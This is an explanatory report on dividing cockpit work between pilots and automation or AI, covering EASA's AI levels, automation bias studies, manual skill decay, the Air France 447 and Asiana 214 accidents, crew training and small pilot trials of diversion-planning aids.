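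*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages, which EASA summarises as acquiring information, analysing it, selecting among the possible decisions, and carrying out the selected action. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. The collision-avoidance system on airliners, for instance, detects another aircraft, predicts its path and selects a manoeuvre, but on most aircraft types a pilot flies it.

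The paper also suggested how to choose the degree of automation. Designers should first ask how an allocation would affect people, including their workload, awareness of the situation and skills. Then they should consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. The paper therefore favours automating the handling of information over automating high-risk decisions.

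The four-stage model includes only one human, but an airliner has two pilots, who catch many of each other's errors. A designer can therefore work through all four stages without noticing that a task has moved from one pilot to the other, or that the pilots have lost a check on each other's work.

### EASA's levels for AI

EASA built its AI levels on the four stages. The definitions in the table are from Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The "end user" is the person who works with the system, such as a pilot or an air traffic controller.

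| Level | Name | Function allocated to the system | Authority of the end user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Human augmentation | Automation support to information acquisition or information analysis | Full |
| 1B | Human assistance | Automation support to decision-making | Full |
| 2A | Human-AI cooperation | Directed decision and automatic action implementation | Full |
| 2B | Human-AI collaboration | Supervised automatic decision and action implementation | Partial |
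| 3A | Safeguarded advanced automation | Safeguarded automatic decision and action implementation | Limited, upon alerting |
| 3B | Non-supervised advanced automation | Non-supervised automatic decision and action implementation | Not applicable |

In the table, "directed" means that the person can cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. "Supervised" means that the person can still intervene in every action, but the system makes some decisions fairly independently, and the two share an awareness of the situation. "Safeguarded" means that, after an alert, the person can override selected decisions and actions when safety or security requires it. "Non-supervised" means that no end user is involved, so nobody can override the system.

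EASA defines authority as "the ability to make decisions without the need for approval from the other member". According to the table, the person has full authority up to Level 2A, and some of it passes to the system at Level 2B. At Level 3 the system has full authority to make and carry out decisions, and the person can override it only in the cases just described. EASA holds the person accountable throughout Levels 1 and 2, even at Level 2B, where the person has only partial authority.

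The boundary is less clear than it appears in the table. Elsewhere in the same document, EASA describes all of Level 2 as involving a partial release of authority. One of its examples of Level 2A is a system that decides whether to land or go around when the aircraft reaches decision height, the point where a crew must have the runway in sight or give up the approach. The pilot can override the decision, but a system that goes ahead unless somebody stops it is deciding without approval, which is authority by EASA's definition. Another Level 2A example is an assistant that sets the aircraft up for landing after the pilot has decided on a course of action. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the assistant would be near level 5 and the landing system at level 6 or above, so two systems with the same EASA label can differ in whether they need the pilot's approval to act.

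The distinction between Levels 1 and 2 has a similar problem. According to the overview, the end user carries out all the actions at Level 1, but according to a later note, Level 1 can include automatic actions, which are irrelevant to the classification. However, EASA tells applicants who are in doubt to assume the higher level.

The AI level is also a poor guide to how automated a cockpit is. EASA classifies only systems that contain a machine-learning model, so a conventional autopilot that lands an airliner in fog has no AI level, while a model that suggests a radio frequency for the pilot to accept or amend is Level 1B. EASA rates danger separately, using an assurance level that depends on how serious a failure would be. Initially, EASA will accept supervised learning (training on labelled examples) only in components below the two most critical assurance levels.

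Proposed Issue 3, which EASA published on June 3, 2026, keeps this structure and extends it at both ends. A paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September lists a new Level 0 for AI that gathers and analyses information but doesn't interact directly with an end user and has no link to a decision. The proposal also explores Level 3 systems, which Issue 2 defined but gave no guidance for, including operations in which the end user is remote or absent, according to EASA's announcement (2026), which invited comments until August 12.

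*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial summary of the proposal's opening chapters, gives the same sublevels from 1A to 3B. It reports that "human-AI teaming" now refers only to Level 2B, whereas Issue 2 used the term for all of Level 2. By this account, as before, the person can override the system at any moment at Level 2, authority starts to pass to the system somewhere within that level, and the system has full authority at Level 3.

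EASA wrote the levels for every area of aviation, including maintenance and air traffic control. It is now moving toward requirements for each area, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). Requirements for airliners would have to account for the end user usually being two pilots who check each other.

### A late change of runway

In an invented example, a flight is 20 miles from touchdown and descending towards runway 22. The first officer is flying and the captain is monitoring. The wind has shifted, and the controller tells the crew to land on runway 27 right instead. Runway 27 left runs parallel to it.

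The new runway has its own radio beam, chart and missed approach (the path the crew follow if they abandon the landing). Selecting the new runway in the flight management system can delete altitude limits or leave a gap in the route. If the aircraft averages 180 knots, the crew have less than seven minutes.

The table shows one plausible way to divide the duties. Airlines differ in the details, and designers could build many systems at each level.

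| Duty | Today | With a Level 1 system | With a Level 2 system | Cross-check at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hear the clearance | Both pilots listen, the captain reads it back, and the controller checks the readback | The system also displays a transcript | The system uses the transcript to prepare the new approach | From Level 1, two separate hearings may become two readings of one transcript |
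| Judge it | Both pilots consider the time, wind and runway length, and the captain has the final say | The system calculates the landing distance and ranks the options of accepting, asking for more time and refusing | At 2A the captain decides, and at 2B the system may accept the change itself | From Level 1, the pilots' separate first opinions; at 2B, their approval beforehand |
| Reprogram | The captain enters the approach, and the first officer checks it before the captain activates it | The system proposes an entry, and the captain accepts or corrects it | The system enters and activates the approach | At Level 2, one pilot's check of the other's entry before it takes effect |
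| Brief | The first officer explains the new approach while the captain follows on the chart | The first officer briefs from a summary by the system | The system gives the briefing, and the pilots can ask questions | At Level 2, the captain's chance to hear what the first officer has misunderstood |
| Verify | Both pilots compare the route with the chart | The system highlights differences, and the pilots still compare | The system checks its own entry and reports the result | At Level 2, a check from outside the system |
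| Fly | The first officer sets the autopilot's targets, and the captain monitors | No change | The system sets the targets, and both pilots monitor | At Level 2, the captain's check on the person who set the targets |

Following one error through the table shows what these losses mean. Suppose somebody hears "27 left" instead of "27 right". Today, if the captain mishears, the first officer may have heard the clearance correctly and can object. The controller should also notice the wrong readback.

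At Level 1, the speech model may get the runway wrong. Suppose both pilots are busy and glance at a transcript that shows "27 left". They could still hear the controller, and EASA would say that they have full authority, but each may take the other's agreement as confirmation when both got the runway from the same screen. The controller can still catch the error when checking the readback.

At Level 2A, the captain approves the change, and the system enters the approach to 27 left, tunes the radio beam, drafts the briefing and compares the route with the chart. The results all agree because they all come from the same wrong word. Previously, the captain would have read the new altitudes while typing them, and the first officer would have checked the entry. Now both pilots can inspect an entry that neither of them made, but this is a different job from catching a colleague's slip, and it isn't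 clearly assigned to either pilot.

A Level 2B system could accept the clearance and start the turn while the pilots were still thinking about it. The pilots would then be checking the decision after the action instead of before it, as they used to. They could still reverse it, but at 180 knots the aircraft covers a nautical mile every 20 seconds.

A different design could avoid this. The captain could select the runway from what he or she heard, before seeing any transcript, and the system could then compare the selection with its own transcript and warn of a difference. Both pilots would still listen, and the speech model would give the crew one more cross-check than today. The system would still be Level 1A because it only processes information for the pilots. A designer can therefore add or remove a cross-check without changing the AI level, so an airline that wants to know the effect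 on its crews would have to examine each duty.

### Fixed and shifting allocation

In the runway example, each duty belongs to the same party on every flight. This fixed allocation is easy to learn and to put into a procedure, but it ignores how busy the crew are. A captain with little radio traffic may prefer to enter the approach by hand, but may be glad to leave it to the automation when also dealing with a hydraulic fault.

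Shifting tasks between pilots and automation as workload changes is meant to help the crew when they need it. Researchers usually call the allocation adaptable if a person triggers the shift and adaptive if the system does. *A.3. Automation roadmap*, from SESAR JU, the European partnership for air traffic management research, describes an adaptable arrangement in which a controller decides which aircraft the automation should guide and can override it. EASA's definition of Level 2B requires the system to be able to reallocate tasks in real time. Its example is a virtual co-pilot that discusses changes of strategy with the pilot in ordinary language.

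EASA sets a system's AI level at the highest level the system can reach, so the AI level stays the same when the division of tasks changes. A level of automation, by contrast, can change between phases of flight or after a failure. A pilot therefore can't tell what a system is doing at a given moment just from knowing that it is Level 2B.

If the pilot triggers the shift, at least one person in the cockpit knows about it. If the system does, its designers must choose a signal:

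- **An event**, such as a change of runway within 20 miles of landing. The pilots can see it and learn the rule, but the system will offer help whether or not they need it.
- **The pilots' performance**, such as 30 seconds without an entry. This reflects what the crew are actually doing, but by then they have lost 30 seconds. They may also be waiting on purpose.
- **A measurement of the pilot**, as in *AdaptiveCoPilot*. This could reveal overload before any mistake, but sensors can misread a person.

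Using workload to decide when tasks change hands also creates a feedback problem. When the system takes over a task, the pilot's workload falls, which prompts the system to hand the task back. The task could go back and forth throughout the approach unless the workload threshold for taking it over is higher than the threshold for returning it, or the system has to keep it for a minimum time.

A system could follow the rule pilots use when they swap roles, announcing that it is ready to enter the approach and waiting for a pilot to accept. The display should then show who has each duty for as long as the arrangement lasts, because a spoken announcement is easy to miss or forget. The other pilot needs this information too. If the captain gives the system the radio during a busy moment, the first officer may still assume that the captain is listening to the controller.

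The system also has to keep track of which tasks the pilots have taken on. On Eastern 401, holding the altitude had become the pilots' job without either of them knowing it. However, the system cannot always wait for a pilot to accept a task, because it may become unable to perform the task before a pilot is ready.

For a short, busy approach, it is probably best to reassign duties when a specific event occurs, under a plan the crew have agreed in advance. For example, they could agree before the descent that after any late runway change, the system will prepare the new route and the captain will approve it. This is nearly as predictable as a fixed allocation, and it provides help when most crews would be busy. EASA asks applicants to document how the end user and the system share tasks, and to include scenarios in which the system performs worse than expected. For a shifting allocation,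 those scenarios should include one in which a pilot does not notice that duties have changed.

### The substitution objection

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), Sidney Dekker and David Woods argue that lists and levels treat people and machines as interchangeable parts with fixed strengths, as if a designer could move a task from one to the other without changing anything else. In their view, a new machine changes the work itself. It gives people new tasks and can create weaknesses that no list includes. They conclude that designers should focus less on how much to automate and more on how people and machines will coordinate.

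They make the same criticism of the four stages, which come from a theory of how people process information rather than from observing practitioners at work. An experienced captain, for example, may begin to judge a clearance, thinking "too close," before the controller has finished the sentence.

The runway change illustrates much of this. If the system enters the approach, the captain types less but no longer reads the altitudes while entering it. The captain must also check the transcript, work out what the system intends and remember which duties it has taken. Today's allocation lists none of these jobs under "reprogram". Giving the entry task to the system may also affect the pilots' vigilance and skill.

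Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens could fairly say they had seen the problem. Their 2000 paper states that automation changes what people do and does not simply replace it, so they ask designers to examine the effects on the operator before choosing a level of automation. The objection is therefore stronger against a designer who assigns tasks from a list than against one who follows their whole method. But the method requires designers to predict how people will work with a machine that does not exist yet, and Dekker and Woods are worried about the changes that designers don't expect.

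Joost de Winter and Dimitra Dodou defend the older list in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (2014). They argue that it captures the most important regularity in automation, which is that there is little point in automating a function unless a machine does it better than a person. This seems right, though incomplete, since nobody who accepts the substitution objection proposes that pilots go back to calculating fuel by hand.

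Korentsides, Keebler and colleagues (2024) adapt the list for AI in *Human-AI Teams in Aviation*, a paper from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University that connects their modified HABA-MABA framework with crew resource management. In their account, AI can process large amounts of data, automate repetitive tasks, offer timely recommendations and adapt to a particular team's needs. They expect dynamic teamwork when people and AI combine their strengths, "provided roles are successfully allocated".

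That proviso matters a good deal because a list of strengths cannot show whether an allocation has succeeded. Korentsides and colleagues count adaptability as a strength of AI, but it can also make AI harder for the crew to predict, as Klein and colleagues warned in their ten challenges. Korentsides and colleagues themselves call for more work on transparency and for real-world testing.

A list is still a reasonable way to produce a first draft of an allocation. Using one, designers would sensibly have software calculate the landing distance and the captain decide whether to accept the change of runway. To test the draft, they would have to put two pilots in a simulator, give the system the wrong runway and see whether either pilot notices.

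## What happens to the pilots' own work when a function is automated?

The pilots have to watch the machine do the job and be ready to take over. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that this can be harder than doing the job. She wrote mainly about industrial plants but took some examples from aircraft. She observed that designers who think of people as unreliable automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an odd collection that includes emergencies nobody foresaw.

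A pilot without a flight management system has to work out when to start descending. A common rule is to allow three nautical miles for every thousand feet, so losing 30,000 feet takes about 90 miles. The pilot repeats the calculation on the way down and so always knows whether the aircraft is too high. A flight management system does the calculation better and includes the winds. Pilots are still supposed to check it with a rough sum, but skipping the check usually has no consequences. When a controller shortens the route and the computer's plan no longer fits, a pilot who has been skipping the check has to do arithmetic that has become unfamiliar.

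The pilot also loses a feel for what the aircraft is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A pilot who takes over from an autopilot may have only a few seconds to do this. Takeovers also tend to happen when something is wrong, so they require more skill than usual from a pilot who has had less practice.

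Monitoring automation is a poor way for pilots to stay prepared. According to the vigilance studies that Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Alarms are therefore needed to detect problems, but someone still has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the most spending on training.

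Bainbridge's paper draws on other people's studies and reports no experiment of its own, but later research mostly agrees with it. Xu's review of cockpit research, *User Centered Design (VII)* (2022), cites a meta-analysis of 18 experiments in which more automation improved performance and reduced workload but weakened people's awareness of the situation and their manual skills. Strauch's *Ironies of Automation* (2017) was still proposing research on the problems Bainbridge described 34 years earlier.

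Automation also changes how the pilots check each other. When one pilot flies by hand with a conventional control column, the other can see their hands move and feel the movement through the second column. When the autopilot flies, both pilots have to find out what it is doing from a few abbreviations on a display.

### Mode confusion

The same action can have very different effects depending on the autopilot's mode. In January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. French investigators were not certain of the cause, but they seriously considered the possibility that the crew wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees and set "33" while the autopilot was in a different mode. In that mode, 33 meant 3,300 feet per minute, a descent several times as steep.

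Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied such errors in the 1990s and found that pilots who knew their automation well in routine use could still lose track of it in unusual situations. In Xu's summary of their work, an "automation surprise" leaves pilots unable to tell what the system is doing, why it is doing it, or why it has changed modes. A modern airliner has dozens of combinations of modes for thrust, pitch and roll, and some mode changes happen without a pilot touching anything.

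Pilots should read the mode display after every change, but many don't do so consistently. Bhana (2010), in *By the Book*, asked 276 American airline pilots how often they deliberately checked the automation mode after a runway change or similar event that required reprogramming. Just over half said they did so at least 86% of the time, and about a fifth said 60% or less. These are the pilots' own estimates, so the true rates are probably lower.

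### Following a false warning

Pilots can also read a display correctly and believe it when they shouldn't. Psychologists call this automation bias, the use of an automated cue as a substitute for looking at the evidence. It leads to omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the automation did not report it, and commission errors, where a person follows an automated instruction without checking it or even though other instruments contradict it. Complacency, a closely related term, means monitoring a system too little because it usually works.

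Linda Skitka and her colleagues, working with NASA, measured both errors. In their first experiment, reported in *Automation*, 80 students did simple flying tasks on a computer, such as keeping a symbol on a target and pressing a button when a gauge went into the red. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. The researchers warned them that the aid sometimes made mistakes but the gauges were always right.

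On six of a hundred occasions, the automated aid gave no alert when it should have. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that conflicted with the gauges or map. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these six instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

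They did this even though they didn't think the aid was perfect. They guessed that it reported events correctly 81% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. The aid still helped overall, since people who had it responded correctly to about 89% of events, compared with 84% for the others. A designer who looked only at the total score would have missed the new weakness.

Professional pilots make these errors too. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of airliners with electronic displays fly simulated trips with opportunities for both types. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a result from this line of research in which pilots received a false engine fire message after being reminded of five other signs of an engine fire. Virtually all of them shut down an engine because of the message, but said afterwards that such a message would not be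 enough on its own.

Mosier and colleagues found that pilots describing their decisions were likely to recall supporting cues that had not been there. This is a problem for crew resource management because a pilot who sincerely reports a cue that never appeared gives the other pilot a false reason to agree.

Skitka's next experiment tested whether a second person would catch such errors. It used 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs, and the pairs did no better. This shows that having a second person present doesn't by itself provide a cross-check. It isn't a fair test of an airline crew, since the second student was busy with multiplication problems and neither had any training in cross-checking. However, Skitka reports that a parallel study with two-pilot crews also found automation bias.

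All of these aids gave short, fixed messages, whereas a language model can also give explanations. An explanation could help a pilot see that a warning is false, but it could also make a false warning more convincing. Yuan and colleagues' models, for example, gave plausible reasons for departing from the handbook. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, published by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, treats over-reliance as a general danger of AI systems.

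### Which skills fade

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) found that the common claim that automation makes pilots forget how to fly is only partly true. Pilots' instrument scanning and hand-flying skills stayed mostly intact, even when they seldom practiced them. They had more trouble with the cognitive tasks of manual flying, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognizing instrument failures.

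In a simulator test at NASA, 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from U.S. airlines, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, flew arrivals, approaches and missed approaches with different amounts of automation. A second pilot carried out orders but offered no advice, so the test was closer to one pilot flying alone than to a normal crew.

Most of the 16 pilots kept close to the assigned course, speed and altitude when flying by hand, although only two said they at least sometimes practised with the autopilot, the autothrottle and the flight director (which displays the steering commands to follow) all switched off. Pilots sometimes flew less accurately with partial automation than with almost none. On the missed approach, they strayed from the assigned speed by more than ten knots in 12 of 32 cases when they steered by hand with the flight director and autothrottle on, but in only 2 of 32 when they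 used the basic instruments.

The pilots' navigation was much worse. Without the flight management computer, only one of the 16 pilots completed the exercise without a significant error. Four read an altitude off the chart, said it aloud, and then failed to descend to it. Three went below the minimum altitude for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning it. They could still work the old radio navigation equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what had to happen next, which Casner described to Inside Science as "flat-out intellectual work".

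The researchers also introduced three instrument faults, with the usual automatic warnings disabled.

| Fault | Pilots who said something was wrong | Pilots who checked other instruments | Pilots who diagnosed it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot's altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| The pilot's heading indicator was off | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
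| All the airspeed readings were wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Almost all the pilots noticed the faults, but many still handled them poorly. During the airspeed fault, 14 pilots correctly lowered the nose at the first stall warning, but only five added thrust. Half of the pilots went on to trigger the warning at least four times, and one triggered it 13 times.

About every two minutes, except during the faults, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Their minds had wandered 20% of the time with the autopilot on and 7% of the time when they flew by hand on basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more stall warnings (0.76). These correlations, from 16 pilots, can't show what caused what, but they fit Casner and colleagues' explanation that pilots keep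 their mental skills only if they follow along while the computer works.

Nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers, so the experiment shows that their skills were weak, but not that they had declined. Mengelkoch and colleagues did measure a decline in 1971. They trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots still handled the controls well, but their memory for procedures and their grasp of the aircraft's position had deteriorated.

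Some early evidence on AI-based aids comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), writing in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, compared colonoscopies that Polish doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced a system that points out suspicious growths. The share of these colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so some other change at the clinics may explain the drop. But spotting a growth depends on perception and judgement rather than manual skill, so the drop is what one would expect from Casner's experiment.

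### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. This account follows the final report of the BEA, the French accident investigator.

The captain had gone to rest a few minutes before the trouble began, leaving two copilots at the controls without making clear how they should share the duties. At 35,000 feet, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and autothrust disconnected because they no longer had consistent airspeed readings, and the flight-control computers dropped the protection that normally prevents a stall. The aircraft was otherwise flyable. The automation had worked as its designers intended, and the pilots now had to fly by hand in thin air, at night, with unreliable airspeed readings.

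The pilot flying took the controls and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to almost 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, which means its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. He may have believed it was flying too fast, as he said at one point that he had the impression of a crazy speed. The pilot monitoring recognised that they had lost the speed readings, saw that they were climbing and told his colleague several times to descend. But he did not identify the stall either, and he was busy calling the captain back.

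The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected, they could not tell him what had happened. By then the warning had become misleading. The computers treated any measured speed below 60 knots as invalid and silenced the warning, so it could stop while the stall was at its worst and start again when the pilot lowered the nose. The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

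The first CRM step to fail was agreeing on what was wrong. Under the procedure for unreliable airspeed, the pilot sets a fixed nose angle and thrust, but neither copilot called for it. The transfer of control failed next, when the pilot monitoring briefly took over and the pilot flying took control back almost at once without saying so. On an Airbus, each pilot has a small sidestick, and moving one does not move the other, so the pilot monitoring could not easily tell that his colleague was still pulling back. He would have felt this through a linked control column.

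The BEA found that neither copilot of Air France 447 had trained to handle the aircraft manually at high altitude with unreliable speeds, so it is hard to blame them for forgetting how to fly. Five years after the crash, 15 of the 16 experienced pilots in Casner's study set off the stall warning when they faced false airspeeds in a simulator.

### Asiana 214

The automation disconnected abruptly on Air France 447, whereas on Asiana Airlines Flight 214 part of it stopped helping the crew while still appearing to be on. The Asiana aircraft, a Boeing 777 with 307 people on board, struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco on July 6, 2013, and three passengers died.

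The NTSB's report describes a visual approach on a clear day, with the radio beam for vertical guidance out of service. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was new to the 777. The pilot monitoring was his instructor and the pilot in command, and a relief first officer watched from behind.

The aircraft was too high, and at about 1,600 feet the pilot flying selected "flight level change" mode to descend faster. But the autopilot's target altitude was set to 3,000 feet for a possible missed approach, so the aircraft began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In flight level change mode, pulling the levers back switched the autothrottle to "hold", in which it does not move the levers or control the speed.

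He believed the autothrottle would still keep the aircraft from getting too slow. The display showed "HOLD", but none of the three pilots registered it. At 500 feet the engines were still at idle and the aircraft was sinking too fast, so the airline's rules required the pilots to abandon the approach. At 200 feet the speed was 118 knots instead of the planned 137. The pilots realised they were low and slow at about this point, but did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when it was too late.

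Announcing the mode change aloud, as "verbalize, verify, monitor" requires, might have stopped this sequence of events. The NTSB found that the crew had not followed standard procedures for communicating about the autothrottle and autopilot. It also blamed the complexity of the two systems and the way Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training described them. Monitoring the speed was the last safeguard, and it failed because the instructor, too, was relying on a system that normally controlled the speed.

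### What automation has done for safety

Even so, fatal accident rates have fallen with each more automated generation of airliners. Airbus publishes accident statistics for its own and other manufacturers' jets, sorted into four generations. In editions from the late 2010s, the first generation had roughly three fatal accidents per million flights over its lifetime. The second, with better autopilots, had about 0.7. The third, which brought electronic displays and flight management systems, had about 0.2, and the fourth, with computerised flight controls and envelope protection, had about 0.1. The A330 and the 777 both belong to the fourth generation.

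Not all of this thirtyfold improvement is due to automation. The newer aircraft also have better engines and have flown in a period of better radar, weather forecasting, maintenance and crew training, including CRM. A generation with a low average can also still include a bad design, as the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 showed. But the difference between generations is so large that it is very hard to argue that automation has made flying more dangerous overall.

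A more reasonable worry is that pilots and automation together have become "brittle", meaning that they perform excellently in situations that somebody planned for but are prone to fail badly in others. Mohrmann (2026) makes this case in *Solving the brittleness problem*. He reports that accidents per million flights fell by 60% between 2001 and 2019, to 1.13, but argues that the improvement is now levelling off. He expects AI to make the brittleness worse if it makes the aircraft harder to understand. The argument is plausible, though a rate that is already very low will tend to level off anyway.

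### What training can repair

Skitka's second experiment compared three briefings. The first group learned that they could check the aid against the gauges, and the second that they had to. The third group also had to check, and learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. On average, the first group followed 3.84 of the aid's six false instructions, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Adding the word "Verify" to every message on the screen made no difference.

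Teaching students about automation bias reduced their commission errors by about a third but did not reduce their omission errors. That makes sense, because people have something to check when a message is false but not when it is missing. The students were tested straight after the lesson, and nobody knows how long the effect would last in an airline. Mosier and colleagues tried making pilots feel accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but they may just have been more careful people in general.

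Recurrent training does not always prepare pilots for unusual faults. In Casner's experiment, seven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings at their airline, but they did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse the same few failures, so pilots learn how to respond to those but not how to investigate a new one.

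Regulators have put more weight on manual flying. In 2013, EASA recommended that airlines include it in recurrent training, and in 2017 the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots disconnect the autopilot when it is safe. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, points out that the rules still don't require regular practice between the annual checks. He counted 73 cases of loss of control in flight between 2010 and 2024, and in 41 of them the reports mentioned poor manual flying, late recognition of the aircraft's state or wrong control inputs. Because he groups these three together, the count doesn't show how many crews lacked skill with the controls and how many misunderstood the situation.

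Leonidov, who works for VietJet Air, proposes a programme of manual flying in the simulator and on ordinary flights. He bases the amount of practice on a simple formula for forgetting:

R(t) = R(0) · e^(−λt)

Here R(0) is the pilot's skill at the last practice, R(t) is the skill left after time t, and λ is the rate of forgetting. Leonidov assumes that mental skills decline by 30% in four months and that a pilot should stay above 80% of the starting level, so a pilot would need to practise about every two and a half months. But he attributes the 30% to Casner and colleagues, who tested each pilot only once and measured no rate of decline. The programme may well be a good idea, but Leonidov has not tested whether it works, and an airline can't use the formula to decide how often to run it.

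The kind of manual flying also matters. A pilot who switches off the autopilot but follows the flight director mostly practises the skills that Casner and colleagues found intact. To practise the skills that had faded, the pilot would have to navigate without the moving map or work out the descent before looking at the computer's answer. Casner and colleagues suggest that ordinary computer-based simulators may be good enough for this, which would make the practice much cheaper than time in a full simulator.

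The FAA and NASA measured general improvements in crew performance from CRM exercises, but those results don't isolate how well crews manage automation. Mohrmann would like training to also teach crews to challenge assumptions and form competing explanations. He argues that decision routines such as FORDEC (facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check) work best when the crew already recognise the failure. The crew of Air France 447 never got past the first step, establishing the facts. Mohrmann has compared his proposed "Airmanship 2.0" with past accidents but has not tested it on crews.

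Airlines are starting to plan similar training for AI. *Implementation of Human–AI Teaming in the Aviation Industry* (Sarikaya, Ziakkas and Altunok, 2026) describes the approach at Turkish Airlines, where two of its three authors work in the flight training centre. The AI systems in the paper help staff plan flights, draw up crew rosters, predict maintenance needs and analyse safety data. None is a cockpit assistant, so the paper contains little about how pilots behave with one.

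Sarikaya and colleagues want instructors to assess AI skills within the competencies that airlines already use. Under situation awareness, for example, a trainee should recognise when the AI is uncertain or its performance is drifting. Under communication, the trainee should say clearly when they disagree with the AI. The scenarios would include ambiguous, conflicting and degraded AI outputs, followed by a structured debriefing. Sarikaya and colleagues also expect staff from different cultures to react differently to the same advice, some accepting it too readily and others dismissing it too readily. A survey of 5,879 pilots in 12 countries, cited by Xu, offers some support for this, as attitudes to automation varied more between countries than between airlines in the same country.

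The paper says that this kind of training improves resilience, but gives no test scores, error rates or comparison with other training. Its evidence is also hard to judge, because the text mentions staff interviews while the table of methods lists only literature, regulations and operational reports. The scenarios with faulty AI seem the most promising part, since trainees would experience the errors themselves. Telling trainees to question the AI's recommendations is less promising, because Skitka's students followed more than half of the false instructions even after learning that they had to check every one.

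## How have AI assistants done in trials with pilots?

Pilots have liked most of the AI assistants they have tried, but few trials have measured whether an assistant improves their flying or decisions. The trials have also been small, with between three and 32 pilots each. They usually took place in a simulator, often with one pilot at a time.

The best evidence comes from trials on choosing a diversion airport. This decision suits an experiment well because the relevant information is scattered across several documents and systems, a computer can rank the airports in seconds, and an experienced pilot may still have good reasons to disagree with the ranking.

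### Choosing another airport

NASA researchers, including Shively, were testing a diversion planner with pilots before they published their proposal for automated teammates. The planner recommended an airport and runway for an aircraft that could not reach its destination. In a simulation that Sadler, Battiste and colleagues described in 2016, 12 airline-qualified pilots acted as ground dispatchers and had to find airports for several aircraft at once. They always saw the recommendation and basic facts about the airports, sometimes with a risk rating, and sometimes with both the rating and the reasons for it. With more explanation, the pilots trusted the planner more and accepted more of its recommendations, but checked fewer of them.

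The researchers took this as support for explaining recommendations. But checking less is an improvement only if the recommendation is right. The planner in these scenarios was supposed to give good advice, so the simulation could not show whether pilots who had read the reasons would catch a bad recommendation.

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, did include a bad one. They recruited 32 professional pilots from four German airlines, all but two of them first officers, with a median of 2,500 flying hours. Each pilot sat alone at an Airbus A320 simulator with a tablet beside it. The tablet listed the surrounding airports in a table, with the weather, the runways, the flying time and the fuel that would be left on arrival. The researchers built four versions and gave each to eight pilots:

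- **Table only.** The pilot could open the table once an emergency had begun.
- **Recommendations.** In an emergency, the system ranked the airports and marked up to three as recommended.
- **Continuous support.** The table stayed open throughout the flight, with possible problems such as a wet runway in yellow or red. The system never recommended an airport.
- **Both.** The pilot had continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

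The ranking came from a scoring formula the researchers tuned by hand, without machine learning. The trial therefore tests how pilots treat a computer's advice, but provides little evidence about how good an AI's advice would be.

Every pilot faced three scenarios in the same order. The first was an engine failure in which the system gave sound advice, because the researchers wanted the pilots to start out trusting it. In the last, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing, and the system recommended Hanover. Hanover is the usual alternative to Hamburg and has good ground connections to it. But other flights bound for Hamburg would be heading there too, and in the real event behind the scenario, Hanover had filled up. The system did not consider traffic, and the researchers had told the pilots that it considered only what was in the table.

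| Version | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic | Average time saved in the engine failure, compared with the table only |
|---|---|---|
| Table only | 1 of 8 | – |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds |

If recommendations made no difference, a gap as large as six pilots to one would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The other two versions did not differ reliably from the table alone. With eight pilots per group, the gap between six and three could also easily be chance, so the trial does not show that continuous support protects pilots from a bad recommendation.

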